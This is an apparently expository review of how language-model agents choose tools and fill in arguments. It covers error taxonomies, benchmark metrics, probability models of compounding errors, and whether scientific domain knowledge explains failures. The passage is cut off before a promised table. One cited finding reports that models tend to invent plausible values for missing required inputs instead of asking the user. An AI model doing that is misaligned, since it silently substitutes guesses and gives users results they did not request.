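# Tool-selection and parameter-filling errors in language-model agents, and the role of specialised scientific knowledge

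## What a tool call is and how it goes wrong

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes actions as well as writing replies. Most of those actions are tool calls. A tool is a function, database query or program that the agent can call by name, such as a weather service or a search of a protein database. The model picks a tool from a list and then fills in its inputs, such as the city whose weather the user wants. Models make tool-selection errors in the first step and parameter-filling errors in the second.

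Scientific tools have a reputation for making tool-selection and parameter-filling errors worse. In *CheMatAgent*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented an agent with 137 tools for chemistry and materials science, and attributed agents' trouble with selection and inputs to the specialised knowledge that chemistry requires. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue much the same for biomedicine in *BioTool*. This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to test without first defining what a tool call consists of and what counts as an error in one.

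### From request to answer

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations, the model writes a structured request for one of them, and ordinary code, not the model, carries out the request and returns the result.

The cycle begins when that code sends the model the user's request and a list of schemas. A schema is a machine-readable description of a tool that gives its name, its purpose, and its parameters with their types. A parameter is a slot in the schema, and an argument is the value the model puts in it. (Engineers also call the numerical weights inside a model parameters, but those are unrelated.) The simplified schema below describes a query to Ensembl, a public genome database, with the parameters from one of Gao and colleagues' examples.

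```json
{
  "name": "get_ld_region",
  "description": "Find pairs of genetic variants that tend to be inherited together.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "species":         {"type": "string"},
      "region":          {"type": "string"},
      "population_name": {"type": "string"},
      "d_prime":         {"type": "number"},
      "r2":              {"type": "number"}
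    },
    "required": ["species", "region", "population_name"]
  }
}
```

Schemas reach the model as text and take up room in its input. OpenAI's current guide, *Function calling*, suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, as a soft rule. Larger collections need a tool retriever, a search step that picks a few candidate tools before the model chooses. OpenAI offers one called "tool search", and Wu and colleagues use one for their chemistry tools. A retriever can itself cause a selection error, because the model cannot choose a tool that the search left out.

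The model may then answer directly, call one tool or call several. For each call it writes the tool's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields. The developer's code passes these to a wrapper, the code that presents an outside database or program to the agent as a tool. The wrapper runs the query and returns data or an error message. The model reads the result, then makes another call or writes its answer. Often a later argument depends on an earlier result. For example, an agent might look up a gene's identifier (the database's exact code for that gene) and then use it to fetch the gene's sequence. Such a sequence of calls is known as a tool chain.

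According to Anthropic, Claude receives a tool's schema and results but never the code behind it. A model therefore fills in arguments using the conversation, the schema, earlier results and what it learned in training. OpenAI recommends that developers apply an "intern test" by checking whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model received. An intern could usually do this with a weather tool, but one with no background in genetics would get stuck on the Ensembl schema, probably at "population_name" and certainly at "d_prime". The intern lacks domain knowledge, meaning the methods, naming conventions and sensible values that a specialist knows and that neither the request nor the schema states.

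Developers can enforce part of the contract automatically. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a feature that makes a model's output match the developer's schema. An earlier "JSON mode" had only made well-formed JSON more likely. OpenAI now recommends this strict mode for every function. It prevents the model from inventing a parameter name, putting text where the schema requires a number or omitting a required field. The model can still supply a wrong value of the right type. The species parameter above accepts any string, so "goat" passes as easily as the name Ensembl actually uses. A developer can list the permitted values, and strict mode will then exclude all others, but this is much less practical for every gene in a genome than for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

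### The errors, and three ways of sorting them

Three papers that introduce benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with known answers) also sort tool-call mistakes into categories. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found seven error patterns using 150 queries on mostly everyday subjects, including films, patents and spaceflight. *CriticTool* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists five categories and uses them to test whether models notice and repair their own errors. *NesTools* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) focuses on tool chains and has the most categories, with five for tools and eight for arguments.

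An agent can make four kinds of tool-selection error. It can call a real tool that does not fit the task. In Kokane and colleagues' tests, for example, one model searched patents by title alone although another tool searched by title and date. The agent can also call a tool that does not exist, or omit one that the task needs. When asked for details of the film *Endgame* and the services streaming it in the United States, GPT-4 looked up the film but not the streaming services. Finally, the agent can make needless calls, which in smaller models often means repeating the same failed call.

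Parameter-filling errors are more varied. GPT-3.5 requested the category "workplace" when asked for jokes about food. Another model invented the parameter names "releasestart" and "releaseend" for a film search whose real parameters were "startyear" and "endyear". A third sent the text "True" where the tool expected the logical value True, which a program may reject. Models also omit required arguments. In a tool chain, a model must also pass results from one call to another, and Han and colleagues distinguish three ways this fails. The model may treat an ordinary argument as if it came from an earlier call, fail to see that an argument should come from an earlier call, or see this but take the wrong value.

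The table matches the three sets of categories. A dash means that the scheme has no category for the error.

| Error | Kokane and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | | | |
| Wrong existing tool | – (shows up as insufficient calls) | Tool selection | Tool selection |
| Invented tool | Incorrect function name | Tool hallucination | Hallucination |
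| Needed tool omitted | Insufficient API calls | – | Tool omission |
| Needless call | Repeated API calls (identical repeats only) | – | Tool redundancy |
| **Parameter filling** | | | |
| Required argument missing | Incorrect argument value | Parameter key | Omission |
| Invented or surplus argument | Incorrect argument name | Parameter key | Redundancy |
| Wrong type | Incorrect argument type | Parameter value | Type |
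| Wrong value | Incorrect argument value | Parameter value | Extraction |
| Earlier result misused | – | – | Three nested-parameter errors |

These disagreements affect comparisons across benchmarks. Kokane and colleagues count a missing argument as a wrong value, Huang and colleagues count it as a wrong key, and Han and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of error. A "value error rate" from Kokane and colleagues therefore includes mistakes that the other two groups leave out. The disagreement over wrong tools is a bigger problem. Kokane and colleagues' "incorrect function name" covers only invented names, so a model can score well on it while constantly picking the wrong real tool.

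Some failures are neither tool-selection nor parameter-filling errors. For example, the output may be in an unreadable format, or a connection may time out. Huang and colleagues classify failures like timeouts separately, as "environment errors", because the model doesn't cause them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, compares the ToolScan list with a four-part scheme from the testing of web interfaces. That scheme adds a final stage, in which the call succeeds but the model misreads the result.

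*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers disturbed an agent's inputs in 15 ways to see which parameter errors followed. Invented parameter names came mainly from the model, while other failures came mainly from problems in its inputs. If that holds for scientific tools, a good part of what looks like ignorance of chemistry may be due to poor documentation or an ambiguous request. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a related finding that when the user leaves out a required value, models tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking.

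### A failed call about goats and a valid but wrong one about proteins

One of Gao and colleagues' examples concerns linkage disequilibrium, the tendency of genetic variants near each other on a chromosome to be inherited together. A user asks which pairs of variants in a given stretch of chromosome 29 show strong linkage disequilibrium in the "NextGen goat population". The right tool is the Ensembl query whose schema appears above. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked it, copied the region correctly, and passed "goat" as the species and "NextGen" as the population. The call failed with an error saying that Ensembl could find no internal name for the species "goat". The reference call, the one a benchmark treats as correct, has "capra_hircus" and "NextGen:All".

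In both of its mistakes, Claude put wrong values in parameters with the right names and types. The goat's Latin name was almost certainly in Claude 4.5 Sonnet's weights, but the model lacked, or failed to apply, the database's naming conventions. The database lists species by Latin name, in lower case and joined by an underscore, and the population's label ends in ":All". This is domain knowledge, though of a basic kind that doesn't require understanding genetics. A small model, Qwen3 4B, got both names right after Gao and colleagues trained it on examples of correct calls.

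This failure also produced an error message. An agent working in a loop would read the message and could look up the species name and try again, but Gao and colleagues scored one call per question and allowed no retries. The message mentioned only the species, so a retry that corrected only the species would still have had the wrong population name.

Valid but wrong calls are far more troublesome. They satisfy the schema and run, but perform a different task from the one intended. BLAST, a standard program for finding similar biological sequences, comes in several versions. The version "blastp" compares a protein with a protein database, while "tblastn" compares a protein with DNA or RNA sequences, which it translates into protein as it runs. Gao and colleagues found models specifying "blastp" where the task needed "tblastn". Both are legitimate values, so neither a type check nor a list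 of permitted values catches the error. If the call also names a protein database, it returns a plausible list of matches. A biologist looking for a protein's relatives in an unannotated genome would get back only proteins that were already catalogued, and might conclude that the genome has no such gene.

Gao and colleagues give two more cases of this kind. Leaving the species out of a query that compares genes across organisms makes Ensembl return results for an organism the user did not mean. Adding a "canonical" flag to a query about a variant's effects limits the answer to the standard version of each gene's transcript and hides effects on the others, some of which may matter clinically. In all these cases the tool works as designed. A related problem, the silent failure, affects the output instead of the input. The call appears to succeed but returns incomplete or altered information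 without warning.

### How benchmarks score a call

Most of the scores compare an agent's calls with the reference calls. Precision is the share of what the agent did that was right, recall is the share of what it should have done that it did, and F1 combines them:

$$P = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{made by the agent}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{in the reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

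Researchers compute these separately for tools and for arguments. Suppose a user asks for the molecular weight of aspirin and its solubility in water at 25 °C, and the solubility tool expects degrees Celsius.

| Reference calls | The agent's calls |
|---|---|
| find_compound(name="aspirin") | find_compound(name="aspirin") |
| molecular_weight(id=2244) | molecular_weight(id=2244) |
| solubility(id=2244, solvent="water", temperature=25) | solubility(id=2244, solvent="water", temperature=298) |
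| – | toxicity(id=2244) |

The agent made four calls, and three of them name a tool in the reference, so tool precision is 3/4, or 0.75. Recall is 1 because the agent called all three reference tools, and F1 is 0.86. For arguments, the agent supplied six values and four match: the name, the identifier twice, and the solvent. The temperature is wrong (298 is the right number in kelvin), and the identifier in the toxicity call has no counterpart in the reference. Precision is 4/6, recall is 4/5 and F1 is 0.73.

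Wu and colleagues report these scores for tools and for parameters. Han and colleagues add the same three scores for the order of calls and for arguments taken from earlier results, plus a stricter "tree" score that requires everything to be right at once. In Kokane and colleagues' error scores, a higher number means fewer errors, so 0.94 for "incorrect argument value" means that 94% of calls were free of that error.

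Exact match is stricter. It is the share of cases in which the agent's call equals the reference call or returns the same result, depending on how the benchmark defines a match. It would mark the solubility call in the aspirin example as entirely wrong. Execution success is far more lenient, because it counts every call that runs and returns any data. If the solubility program accepts 298 °C, all four of the agent's calls succeed. The two scores can differ widely. On Gao and colleagues' biomedical questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 89.4% execution success and 6.5% exact match.

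It would be a mistake to read that whole gap as error, and the goat question shows why. The trained Qwen model asked Ensembl for pairs with a D′ of at least 0.8, whereas the reference call asked for an r² of at least 0.5. D′ and r² are two standard measures of linkage, and the user had said only "strong". They do not pick out the same pairs. Say one variant occurs on half of all chromosomes and another on a tenth, and the rarer one always appears alongside the commoner one. Then

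$$D = 0.1 - (0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.05, \qquad D' = \frac{0.05}{0.05} = 1, \qquad r^2 = \frac{0.05^2}{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.11$$

The pair easily passes the Qwen model's threshold but fails the reference's. Many geneticists would prefer r² here, but the question doesn't specify which measure to use, so a score that requires the same output as the reference penalises defensible choices as well as bad ones. Gao and colleagues also report a softer score, the average similarity in meaning between the text returned by the agent's call and the text returned by the reference call. This score penalises defensible choices less, but it may also miss some real mistakes.

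The last score, the final-answer pass rate, is the share of tasks in which the agent's answer agrees with a reference answer, regardless of the calls it made. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge agreement. Better call scores don't always mean a higher pass rate, because an agent can answer from memory after a bad call or answer wrongly after a good one. In Wu and colleagues' multi-step chemistry test, a specially trained Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-4o-mini on both F1 scores but passed slightly less often.

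### The claim, and two ways to read it

In their introduction, Wu and colleagues motivate their agent by writing that agents struggle to select tools and generate accurate parameters "due to the specialized knowledge required in chemistry". Their main experiments compare models only on chemistry and materials tools, so they cannot show that chemistry makes these errors worse than they are with everyday tools.

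The sentence can also mean two different things. One is that the model never learned something the task requires. Wu and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they explain that they documented every tool and gave the parameters uniform names because chemistry has many compounds and reactions that large models may not know. The goat call fits this reading fairly well. The other is that the model's own knowledge misleads it. For example, the committee that names human genes changed MARCH1 to MARCHF1 in 2020 because spreadsheets kept turning the old symbol into a date. A model that learned from decades of older papers may well write MARCH1, and a tool that accepts only current symbols will find nothing. Wu and colleagues also recognise this second problem, and list reliance on "outdated pretraining knowledge" among their agent's limitations.

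The two readings predict different things. If knowledge is missing, better documentation, worked examples or training on correct calls should reduce errors, especially in arguments that only a specialist could fill. If the problem is the model's reliance on its memory, extra documentation may not help much, because the model can produce an answer without consulting it. The model would then probably skip tools it ought to call or override their results, most often in areas where it learned a great deal that has since changed.

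A low score on a chemistry benchmark isn't enough to tell whether a lack of specialised knowledge caused the errors, because scientific toolkits differ from everyday ones in other ways, such as size and the number of near-duplicate tools. For example, 82 of Wu and colleagues' 137 tools come from a single materials package. Kokane and colleagues found lower accuracy wherever tools had similar names, and their queries were about subjects such as films and patents, which require no knowledge of chemistry. To show that a lack of specialised knowledge causes the errors, an experiment has to change the subject while keeping those features the same, or supply the knowledge and see whether the errors go away.

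## Theory: why errors grow with more tools, more arguments and longer chains

Any toolkit, whatever its subject, becomes harder to use as it gains tools, as the tools gain arguments, and as tasks need longer chains of calls. A model would therefore make more errors with a large scientific toolkit than with a weather service, even if it knew all the science. Elementary probability explains why, and also shows where the need for specialised knowledge could add further errors.

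### More tools

A typical tool retriever scores how closely each tool's description resembles the request, then passes on the tools with the highest scores. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, prove that such a search gets worse as the collection grows, a result they call "monotonic degradation". Suppose that only one of N tools is right and that its similarity score is s. The other N−1 tools are distractors. If F(s) is the chance that any one distractor scores below s, and the distractors' scores are independent, then the chance that the right tool beats them all is

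$$P(\text{right tool wins}) = F(s)^{N-1}$$

Each extra tool multiplies this chance by a number below one. The score s varies from request to request, so Lu and colleagues average over its possible values, where f(s) is the probability density of s:

$$P_N = \int F(s)^{N-1} f(s)\, ds$$

The average also falls with every added tool, as long as distractors sometimes outscore the right one.

If each wrong tool independently has a 0.5% chance of outscoring the right one, the right tool ranks first among 10 tools with probability 0.995⁹, or about 96%. That falls to about 51% with 137 tools, the size of Wu and colleagues' chemistry toolkit, and to about 0.01% with 1,780.

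The theorem guarantees a decline but not how fast it happens, and using a single fixed score for every request exaggerates the speed. Suppose that no distractor ever outscores the right tool in half of all requests, while each distractor has a 1% chance of doing so in the other half. The average chance is still 0.5%, but the right tool is now selected 63% of the time among 137 tools and 50% among 1,780. Real declines seem to be gentle. *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports that a basic retrieval method selected 49% of the needed tools from a collection of 4,000 and 45% from one of 8,000, whereas the fixed-score formula implies a fall to about 24%.

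The assumption of independent scores is unrealistic because tools with similar descriptions get similar scores. If one of two similar tools outscores the correct tool, the other probably does too, so adding the second raises the error rate less than the formula predicts.

Assuming that distractors are random causes an error in the opposite direction, which probably matters more. Lu and colleagues give the example of two thermodynamic calculators that differ slightly in their input assumptions. A retriever could easily rank the wrong calculator first in half of cases. A collection of ten tools that includes such a pair would then have a success rate of 0.5 × 0.995⁸, or 48%, which is lower than the rate for 137 tools with random distractors. Removing the other eight tools would raise it only to 50%.

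Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, proposes a formula for a model's accuracy that separates the two effects:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + (N/\kappa)^{\gamma}} - \varepsilon I$$

The first term falls as the number of options N passes a capacity κ, and the second subtracts a penalty for I, the similarity among the options. Li tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, using "skills", which are tools packaged with instructions. The models chose perfectly among 20 dissimilar skills, but accuracy fell by 18–30% when the 20 were ten skills and a lookalike for each. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may well lose less accuracy.

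Specialised knowledge could matter when an agent has to choose between similar tools. Two everyday tools, such as a patent search by title and one by title and date, differ in ways that anyone can see in the schema. But two thermodynamic calculators may both have the description "computes molar volume from temperature and pressure", although one assumes an ideal gas. A chemist knows that this assumption fails at high pressure. A model that lacks this knowledge or doesn't use it has no basis for choosing between the calculators.

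The theorem also assumes that the collection always contains exactly one right tool and that the model always picks one. A larger collection is more likely to contain the tool a task needs, which may be why GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on Lu and colleagues' physics questions rose from 60% to 64% as the library grew from 100 tools to 500. However, GPT-4o's accuracy on chemistry questions fell from 64% to 58% under a different search method. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) allows for more than one right tool. Models can also decline to choose. In *Skill-Use* (2026), larger libraries mainly led models to call nothing, and wrong picks were less of a problem.

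### How many tools to show the model

A retriever can pass on a shortlist instead of a single tool, so that the right one only has to come near the top. But a long shortlist will often contain the right tool by luck. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for luck with a measure called bits over random, or BoR:

$$\text{BoR} = \log_2\frac{P_{\text{obs}}}{P_{\text{rand}}}, \qquad P_{\text{rand}} = 1 - \binom{N-R}{K}\Big/\binom{N}{K}$$

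Here N is the number of tools in the collection, K is the number on the shortlist and R is the number that suit the request. P_obs is the share of requests for which the shortlist contains at least one suitable tool, and P_rand is the share that a random shortlist of the same length would achieve. Each bit represents a doubling of P_obs relative to P_rand. If only one tool is suitable, P_rand is K/N.

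In the worked example, an agent has 58 tools, four of which suit a typical task. Five tools picked at random include a suitable one 31% of the time, so even a perfect retriever can score at most log₂(1/0.31), or 1.7 bits. With 20 tools, random picking succeeds 83% of the time and the maximum score drops to 0.28 bits. With all 58, random picking always succeeds and the maximum score is zero.

Repantis, Singh and colleagues connect this collapse to the wrong choices that agents make when they have many tools. The connection is weaker than it looks, because BoR measures the shortlist and not the model's choice from it. A shortlist of every tool scores zero by definition, but a model that always picked a suitable tool from all 58 would still beat a random pick, which is suitable 4 times in 58, by 3.9 bits.

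It is more useful to split selection into two steps:

$$P(\text{right tool}) = P(\text{on the shortlist}) \times P(\text{chosen, given that it is there})$$

A longer list raises the first factor and tends to lower the second. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) measured both factors with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 370 functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general benchmark of tool calls. It compared fixed lists with lists whose length a small program set for each request. The program was trained with a reward derived from BoR.

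| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Chosen when on the list | Right tool overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The fixed list of five did slightly better overall, although Claude chose less accurately from it. Claude had to pick exactly one tool and could not decline. When the retriever ranked the right tool second to fifth, Claude chose it from the list of five only 60.9% of the time. Requests that a retriever gets wrong also tend to be hard for the model, so the model can correct only some of the retriever's mistakes.

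### More arguments and longer chains

Once the model has chosen a tool, it still has to fill in the arguments:

$$P(\text{right call}) = P(\text{right tool}) \times P(\text{all arguments right, given the right tool})$$

Suppose an agent picks the right tool 99% of the time and fills each argument correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets a four-argument call entirely right about 95% of the time (0.99⁵) and a ten-argument call about 90% of the time. Errors within a call are probably correlated, though. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) warns that a formatting mistake in a model's output may be a sign that the rest of its reasoning is wrong.

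The same multiplication applies along a tool chain. If every call has to be right and each one is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right with probability

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86 \text{ after three calls}, \qquad 0.95^8 \approx 0.66 \text{ after eight}$$

Small differences between toolkits in success per call therefore grow along a chain. If lookalike tools lower the success rate per call from 95% to 90%, success over three calls falls from 86% to 73%, and over eight calls from 66% to 43%. *ToolMATH* (2026) found in practice that the number of steps was the main source of difficulty and that lookalike tools did the most harm on longer tasks.

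It is hard to test whether errors compound over longer chains. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots that answer questions about program code, found that a tool-using agent built on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model got 25.0% of results right, against 58.3% for a rival design. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and at 90% accuracy per step, roughly 59% of runs would finish without an error. This is consistent with compounding, but the study did not isolate it as the cause. The agent also went round in exploratory loops and misread correct results, neither of which is a wrong tool call.

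Multiplying per-call success rates is also the wrong model for tasks that tolerate small errors. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the information in a chain drifts from the truth. It proves that the total distortion grows only in proportion to the number of calls T, and rarely strays from that trend by more than a multiple of √T. This linear growth is compatible with a high chance of at least one error. An agent that errs independently on 5% of calls makes 0.4 errors on average in eight calls, yet about a third of its eight-call chains contain an error. A literature summary can tolerate a slightly wrong source, but a chain that looks up a gene's identifier and then fetches its sequence usually fails if the identifier is wrong.

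### Correlated errors and recovery

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat the simple power law as no more than a baseline. They replace the fixed error rate with one that can change as the run proceeds:

$$P(\text{no failure in } N \text{ steps}) = \prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-\lambda_t)$$

Here λ_t is the probability that the run fails at step t, given that it has not failed before then. Earlier events in the run can raise or lower λ_t, so the true figure can be above or below the baseline.

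The success rate on long chains is higher than the baseline, which assumes independent errors, when errors cluster in certain tasks. If an agent never errs on 90% of tasks and gets half its calls wrong on the other 10%, its average is still 95% per call, but it completes eight-call chains 90% of the time instead of 66%. Missing domain knowledge could plausibly produce this pattern, since an agent that doesn't know how a database names species will fail on every call that needs a species name. The agent would do better than the baseline on average, but rerunning the failed tasks would help little.

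Success falls below the baseline when later calls are harder than the single calls used to measure the error rate. By the eighth call, the model's input contains many earlier results, some of which may be wrong. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately inserted wrong earlier outputs and the model's later accuracy fell.

Recovery works in the agent's favour. If a call is right with probability p and the agent repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do harm, the effective rate per call is

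$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r$$

The fraction r depends heavily on whether the agent can see that something went wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which researchers injected faults into tools' outputs. Agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%. If an agent with p = 0.95 repaired every error it flagged at those rates, it would complete eight-call chains 96% of the time with explicit errors and 85% with plausible ones. Both figures are optimistic, because flagging an error doesn't fix it and an agent may be worse at spotting its own mistakes than a tool's. The gap still matters for science because, although the goat query returned an error message, a BLAST search with the wrong program returns a believable list of proteins.

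Wang and colleagues also give a simple model of longer runs, with illustrative numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of failing for good. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs survive if the agent never recovers, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step. In a model like this, the ability to recover matters more for long runs than a modest improvement in accuracy.

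*When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types.

### Where an argument's value comes from

Specialised knowledge can affect arguments much more than it affects the choice between similar tools. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, describe an argument's value as a source plus a transformation. The source is a piece of text, which the model copies, reformats or uses to infer something new. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* considers three sources: the user's request, the tool's documentation and the results of earlier calls. A fourth source is what the model remembers from its training. *SAP* (2026), a method for producing training data, has a label for values that the model creates itself, and *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents,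 accepts "standard domain mappings" as a legitimate source.

The goat query from Gao and colleagues' benchmark shows how the sources combine.

| Argument | Reference value | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| region | The stretch of chromosome 29 in the question | The request, copied |
| species | capra_hircus | "Goat" from the request, and the database's naming convention from memory |
| population_name | NextGen:All | "NextGen" from the request, and the labelling convention from memory |
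| r2 | 0.5 | A sense, from memory, of what geneticists count as "strong" |

Both of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's mistakes were in values that depended on memory. It could have avoided the species mistake by first calling a tool that lists the database's species names, then taking the name from that result instead of from memory.

The rest of this argument is reasoning, not a measured result. Scientific conventions are often missing from both the request and the schema because the specialists writing either one take them for granted. Everyday tools have unstated conventions too. In an example from *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, a model passed "Australia" to a tool that required a region code. But country codes are common in training text, while the label for a population of goats is rare. When a model can get a value only from memory, it is as reliable as its training on that point, which may be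 poor for obscure conventions.

The effect could be large. Suppose a model copies three of a call's five arguments at 99% accuracy and fills the other two from memory at 80%. Even with the right tool, it gets the whole call right only 62% of the time, and a chain of three such calls right 24% of the time. If the documentation stated the two conventions and the model then filled those arguments at 99% as well, the figures would be 95% and 86%.

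Existing data neither confirm nor refute this. Ma and colleagues compared values by source on two everyday benchmarks and found little difference. In one, 77% of the values that matched a default in the schema were correct, against 75% of those visible in the conversation. In the other, 83% of the values found only in earlier parts of the history were correct, against 82% of visible ones. Neither comparison isolates memory. On a set of financial queries, only 45% of values with no traceable source were correct, against 97.5% of visible ones. However, the wrong calls in that set were made by taking correct calls and changing one argument by rule, so the gap is weak evidence about the mistakes that models make.

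If this reasoning is right, models should copy coordinates from a question, or identifiers from an earlier result, about as accurately with scientific tools as with everyday ones. The extra errors with scientific tools should be in values that models recall from memory. Everyday tools with equally obscure conventions should cause the same trouble. Larger models should make fewer errors, since they remember more.

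Many errors in remembered values should produce valid but wrong calls, which an automatic checker would struggle to catch. Ma and colleagues tested seven models as judges of argument values and found that all of them accepted correct values less often when no text in their input stated what the value should be. Giving three of the judges the full history did not help them distinguish correct from incorrect values when the values had no traceable source. A judge that doesn't know the convention has the same difficulty as the agent in determining the correct value.

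Tool-selection errors should depend much more on how many similar tools the agent has to choose from than on the subject, except where telling two tools apart takes specialist knowledge. If agents making scientific calls get the arguments they copy wrong as often as the ones they recall from memory, then long chains, crowded toolkits or poor documentation would be a better explanation than missing knowledge of chemistry or biology.

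## Benchmarks of everyday tools: how often selection and arguments fail

The best-known test of tool calling is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which covers mostly everyday functions. It checks the tool name, parameter names and values in each call against a reference call. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the leaderboard's first three versions. The first two contained only single requests, which needed one call, several independent calls or a plain reply. Version 3 added requests with missing details and conversations with several tasks, but only about 16% of its tasks depended on earlier turns. None of the three versions had a task that needed a chain of dependent calls.

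He, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, point out that the leaderboard also relies heavily on overall accuracy, which doesn't show what kind of mistake a model made. Other benchmarks separate the kinds of error, but most of them tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their percentages probably overstate how often the best models of December 2026 fail. The differences in failure rates between kinds of task are more likely to still hold.

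### Which error is more common

On Yu and colleagues' benchmark, models failed mostly at choosing tools. The benchmark has 1,024 conversations of one to four linked tasks, and a language model generated its tools from a public directory of services. Some tasks need one tool, some need several, some need only a reply, and some leave out a detail that the agent has to ask for. Yu and colleagues attributed 76% of GPT-4o's errors to the choice of tool. In another 15%, the model gave a wrong parameter value, in 8% it made a value up, and in 0.2% it invented a parameter name. OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate model they tested, and 83% of its errors involved the choice of tool.

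*Advancing and Benchmarking Personalized Tool Invocation for LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PTBench, a benchmark of 1,083 requests about shopping, takeaway food, entertainment, work and travel. GPT-4-turbo named the right tool for 92% of requests and chose the right set of parameters for 77%, but it got all the parameter values right for only 35%.

Much of this disagreement comes from what each benchmark counts as selection. Yu and colleagues' agents had to decide whether to call a tool at all, and they often decided wrongly. GPT-4o failed 64% of the tasks where it should have asked for a missing detail and 25% of those that needed only a reply. If the four kinds of task were equally common, as the published percentages imply, these two kinds account for nearly half of GPT-4o's failures. Made-up values were only 8% of its errors, so most of its failures to ask for a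 missing detail must have been counted as something else, presumably as tool errors. Scoring also stopped at an agent's first mismatched action, so a wrong tool hid any later argument errors.

PTBench doesn't test whether a model can decide when to ask the user for missing details. Its instructions forbid such questions, and a user profile supplies the details instead, such as the delivery address for a hamburger order. PTBench also leaves the hardest selection decision, the choice of platform, out of its tool-name score. Each subject area has three platforms with similar functions, and the model has to infer from the user's history which one that person would prefer. GPT-4-turbo chose the right platform 55% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. If platform choice counted as tool selection, selection would look nearly as hard as filling in the arguments.

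The 35% figure also understates how often the model got individual arguments right, because one wrong value fails the whole set. GPT-4-turbo correctly filled 81% of the values stated in the request and 68% of those it had to find in the profile. If a call had four values and the model got each one right 77% of the time, all four would be right 35% of the time. Every model Huang and colleagues tested did worse on values from the profile than on values from the request.

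*Seal-Tools* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an older dataset, shows how selection errors can also lower a score for arguments. ChatGPT generated its 4,076 tools and about 14,000 requests that use them. In the main test, a retriever gave each model five candidate tools. On requests that needed several tools, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT had an F1 score of 67 for arguments, which rose to 83 when the prompt contained only the necessary tools. About half of the apparent shortfall in arguments therefore came from tools that the retriever missed or the model misjudged.

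Wu, Zhu and colleagues also sorted the argument errors of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model they had trained on their data. The model left out required arguments in 7% of cases, added arguments the user had not mentioned in 9%, and misunderstood the request or failed to convert a value to the required format in 14%. Most of the other errors were wrong keywords taken from the request. This is to be expected, because ChatGPT wrote the requests from the argument values and was instructed to mention all of them. Filling in the arguments was therefore mostly a matter of finding the right words, and required little outside knowledge.

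He and colleagues report errors that are hard to classify as either selection or argument errors. TRAJECT-Bench has 1,228 tools in ten everyday areas, such as travel, music and email, and pairs each set of calls with an explicit request and an indirect one. For example, the explicit request might ask the agent to sort hotels by review score, while the indirect one asks for hotels with a good record. Models had trouble inferring the right tools from indirect requests. They also confused similar tools and made "parameter-blind" selections, choosing tools without regard to their parameters. Such an error would often look like a bad argument, although it began with a bad choice of tool.

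In a chemistry benchmark, tool selection will probably look like the main problem if the requests state every argument value, whereas filling in arguments will look harder if the agent has to infer values. Either result could appear even if the model knows at least as much about chemistry as about shopping.

### What makes arguments go wrong

*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* contains the most detailed experiment on parameter-filling errors with everyday tools. The researchers first read through the calls of ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, and sorted its mistakes until three annotators agreed almost perfectly. They ended up with five categories:

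- **Missing information:** the model leaves out an argument that the task needs.
- **Redundant information:** the model adds a valid argument that the user didn't ask for, such as limiting a job search to the United States.
- **Hallucinated name:** the model invents a parameter, such as "page_size" for a tool that has no such parameter.
- **Task deviation:** the value doesn't match the request, such as "US" in a question about Australia.
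- **Specification mismatch:** the value breaks the tool's rules, such as "world" for a region parameter that doesn't accept it.

The researchers then collected 600 runs from each of four models and treated each model's original calls as correct. They reran the tasks after changing the documentation, the request or the results of earlier calls in one of 15 ways and checked whether the new arguments matched the old ones. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o-mini's runs with each of the three most common failures.

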